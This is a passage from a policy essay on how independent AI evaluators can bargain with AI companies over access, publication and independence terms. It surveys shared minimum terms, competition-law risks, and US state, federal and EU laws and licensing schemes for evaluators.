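Nobody can estimate *p* this precisely, and an evaluator that needs the fee will be tempted to guess low. It can at least write down an estimate before discussing money, based on whether the client has improved its terms before, who else could start in time, and how much the client needs an evaluator the public trusts. In October 2026, Anthropic seems to have taken only days to drop its demand for strict control over publication, at least in talks with some evaluators. This doesn't prove that a refusal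 caused the change, but it suggests that a company that has publicly promised independence may give way under pressure.

### Shared minimum terms

Evaluators can make substitutes scarcer by insisting on the same minimum terms. In the example with four possible replacements, if three of them keep to the minimum, only one remains, with a 30 per cent chance of accepting. This raises *p* from 12 per cent to 35, just enough to make refusing the better choice. A group can therefore succeed without including everyone, but it could fail if one member abandons the minimum.

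The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets out five conditions for embedded evaluations and is the closest thing to an agreed list. Some parts are precise enough for an evaluator to refuse over, but others need a definition before anyone could say a client had broken them.

| Condition in the letter | Clear grounds for refusal | Needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The company owns or governs the evaluator, controls its text, or ties its pay to the findings | What counts as "significant" other business |
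| Differing viewpoints | The contract bans the evaluator from reporting disagreements with other evaluators or with company staff | How many evaluators a company needs, and for which risks |
| Transparency | The evaluator can't describe its access and terms, can't go directly to the board, or faces redactions with no time limit | Which "critical interests in intellectual property" justify a redaction |
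| Protection from retaliation | None as written | What "reasonable" protection against lawsuits is, and what funding would give evaluators enough confidence |
| Access | The company won't allow private conversations with relevant staff | Which employees count as "highly privileged" |

The access condition is easier to apply if the evaluator uses the letter's comparison with senior employees who do similar risk assessments. The evaluator can ask which systems whoever writes the company's internal risk report can open, then check its own access against that list. The condition on viewpoints is mostly about a company's whole programme, so it would make little sense for one evaluator to refuse because the company hadn't hired a second.

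The transparency condition is the hardest to enforce. Anthropic could argue that its heavy redactions in November protected critical intellectual property, and METR would have no agreed test for disputing this. The letter also calls for a "time-limited redaction process", which could mean that the company has a fixed period to request cuts or that the cuts eventually expire, and a contract should provide for both.

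The letter sets out what companies should do, but its signatories do not promise to refuse anything. They signed in a personal capacity, so it does not commit their organisations. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it, and two months later Transluce accepted its pilot at OpenAI with less access than the letter calls for. This was reasonable for a short pilot with a narrow subject, but it also means companies have little reason to treat the letter as a threat.

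A list for joint use should be shorter. Three terms would do for any work that the client will cite in public:

- the evaluator's pay doesn't depend on its findings;
- the client can't block the report or rewrite it;
- the evaluator can describe every restriction that affects its conclusions.

A lawyer could check a contract against these minimum terms in an hour, and none would require a company to reveal a secret. Access doesn't belong on the list, because how much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is testing. Evaluators would gain more from a low minimum they all keep than from a high one they abandon when an attractive offer arrives.

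### Objections to refusing together

Evaluators compete for contracts, so an agreement among them to turn down work may be illegal under competition law. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against about 100 lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said better pay would help poor defendants, but the Court did not accept this as a defence. In 1986 it had ruled against dentists in Indiana who agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers might make bad treatment decisions if they relied on X-rays alone.

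The second case is more relevant because the dentists were not fixing a price. Evaluators have a better argument than the dentists did, since they would be insisting on giving people more information rather than less, but they can't be sure a court would agree. The safer course is to publish a standard and let each evaluator decide alone whether to follow it, without discussing fees or particular clients. That makes the standard weaker, because no evaluator can count on the others to follow it. Any group of evaluators that wants firmer promises from its members needs legal advice first.

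Shared terms could exclude organisations with less money or access. Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 presupposes that an evaluator has enough access to be assessed. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access had partial independence at most. In an international exercise in 2025, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show them running any models.

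A rule that independent evaluators must run their own tests would shut out people with knowledge that richer institutions lack. This is another reason for the minimum terms to restrict what clients may do rather than specify what equipment evaluators must have. Small evaluators would still find it harder to refuse, since one contract might provide a third of their income. A donor could help by replacing part of the fee an evaluator gives up when it refuses a contract over these terms.

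Companies can also hire evaluators outside the group. Anthropic chose Accenture, which sells Claude to other businesses, so companies aren't limited to the specialist nonprofits. A company that looks elsewhere may want fresh ideas rather than leniency. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite a warning that many current evaluators share social networks and ideas about AI risk with the staff of the companies they assess. This could create a "monoculture" whose members overlook the same problems. Readers can't tell a company's motive from its choice of firm, but they can learn a good deal from the contract if its terms are public.

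### What laws have fixed so far

A law can bind every evaluator and can also require clients to get an evaluation. But no current law or bill provides everything that an evaluator would otherwise have to negotiate.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Access | Publication | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for developers that sign it | Covered, though "adequate" is open to dispute | Developers report external evaluations to regulators | The developer |
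| Massachusetts Senate proposal | In negotiation between the two chambers | Everything reasonably necessary | The evaluator publishes its own report | The developer |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No guarantee, because SB 813 doesn't require anyone to have an evaluation | No guarantee, for the same reason | The client, but only from a state register for some audits from 2029 |

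Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. The EU's AI Act still requires a developer that doesn't sign to evaluate its most powerful models, but it doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation.

The Code has an exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, and a developer might claim it if every evaluator turns down the same bad contract. An evaluator that refuses should therefore do so in writing and state the terms it would have accepted. Regulators could then see that the developer had found an evaluator and rejected reasonable terms.

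The strongest proposal is part of a Massachusetts economic development bill. The state Senate adopted it as an amendment in July 2026, according to state senator Will Brownsberger's page *Economic Development Bill*. It would require the largest frontier developers to engage an outside evaluator at least once every 120 days to assess catastrophic risks. These are events that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion or more in property damage, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

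The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would settle several matters that evaluators now have to negotiate. The evaluator would get the developer's most capable models and unredacted versions of its published documents, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to relevant questions. The developer could restrict note-taking and require the evaluator to work on the developer's premises.

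The evaluator would have to publish its report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, with redactions only on grounds set out in the bill. It would also judge whether the redactions in the developer's own risk report were appropriate, and say whether it disagreed with any of that report's claims.

The developer would still choose the evaluator, and could pay it at market rates if no other funding existed. As some protection against a lenient choice, the amendment would require the evaluator, before accepting, to certify its independence to the state attorney general and disclose its funding and any recent work for the developer. The attorney general would also write standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system, and could publish ratings that reflect each evaluator's record of finding real problems. Such ratings would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but the amendment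 doesn't require the attorney general to publish them.

The schedule could also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. Each developer would need at least three evaluations a year, or 15 across five developers, plus an annual audit of its compliance with the law. Few organisations can do this work, and a developer that lost its evaluator would soon be breaking the law. However, new firms might rush to meet the demand before they were competent.

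The proposal may not become law. The House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 without any rules on frontier AI (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers have been trying to agree on one text since 30 July, and were still talking on 3 December. The bill expires if it doesn't reach the governor before the session ends on 5 January 2027. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, doesn't expect lawmakers to finish every bill in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

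Congress could also override a state law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft US senators were negotiating in September would do so, though it would also let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Where the companies stand

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal and has called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI would prefer every state to copy Illinois, which passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual outside audits from 2028. Auditors there will mainly check whether developers follow their own safety rules and make the disclosures the law requires.

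Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work in the US, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluations are like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison describes the extra work well, but it's a weak argument against doing it, because an inspection that covers only the brake lights would miss a dangerous fault in the engine.

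OpenAI also says the evaluations would delay the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. But the evaluations would take up employees' time, which could slow a release.

A better argument from OpenAI is that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more resources and access to classified systems (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). This makes sense for some tests of cyber and biological weapons. But the Massachusetts evaluators would publish detailed reports on each developer's safeguards, which federal testers don't yet do.

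*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress made a different objection to the Illinois law. They said an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. The objection is weak against an audit that compares a company's conduct with its own written rules. It is stronger in Massachusetts, where the evaluator has to judge the risk itself. Even there, an evaluator can describe a risk, and say how uncertain it is, without certifying anything.

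Both developers favour laws close to what they already do. Anthropic publishes risk reports and has METR review them, so the Massachusetts rules would probably be easier for it to follow than for a rival. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposals for federal law. This doesn't make either company's arguments wrong, but evaluators can cite the companies' support for these laws in negotiations. Anthropic, for example, has endorsed a bill under which evaluators publish their own reports and developers can't veto them, so an evaluator could ask Anthropic to put the same terms in their contract now.

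### Licensed verification organisations

Several states are trying to control who may act as an evaluator. California's governor signed two such laws on 9 September. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" that show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only auditors on the register may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not count.

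The register could stop clients from replacing a strict auditor with an unqualified one, but they could still switch to a lenient registered one. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Kalkar and colleagues describe several related schemes. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 creating a pilot in which the state will approve up to five organisations to check AI systems. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives companies a good reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the approved organisation that is easiest to satisfy.

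A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed organisation. A separate discussion draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove one way clients can retaliate.

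A licence that banned evaluators from accepting certain contract terms could solve the problem of substitutes, because any licensed replacement would have to refuse the same terms. Evaluators also wouldn't need an agreement among themselves, which might break competition law. Kalkar and colleagues propose going further, with rules that would require the evaluator to list the evidence it needs before testing begins. A public body would check that the list was proportionate, and an arbitrator would make binding decisions when the client objected. A finding of insufficient evidence would count as a valid result, so a client couldn't avoid an unfavourable finding by withholding records.

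Most of these schemes let the client choose the evaluator. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits were unreliable when plants chose and paid their own auditors. Licensing removes the worst evaluators, but clients can still choose the most lenient of those who remain. Randomly assigning evaluators from a licensed pool would prevent that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* suggests that the government run the assessments itself instead. It argues that with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private market from nothing. Government testers have no fee to lose, but a government that wants its country's companies to win could still press them for a favourable result.

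Most of these laws and bills concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks, so they would do little for someone evaluating a hospital's referral software. Even an auditor with legal powers can struggle to get evidence that the client doesn't hold. When Michigan's auditor general examined the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside software company for data about the agency's own algorithm and failed to provide complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the law oblige developers to share such information with whoever evaluates a deployed system. Until it does, an evaluator working for a hospital or a bank should ask for written confirmation that the software's developer will cooperate, and refuse to draw any conclusion that depends on evidence only the developer holds.
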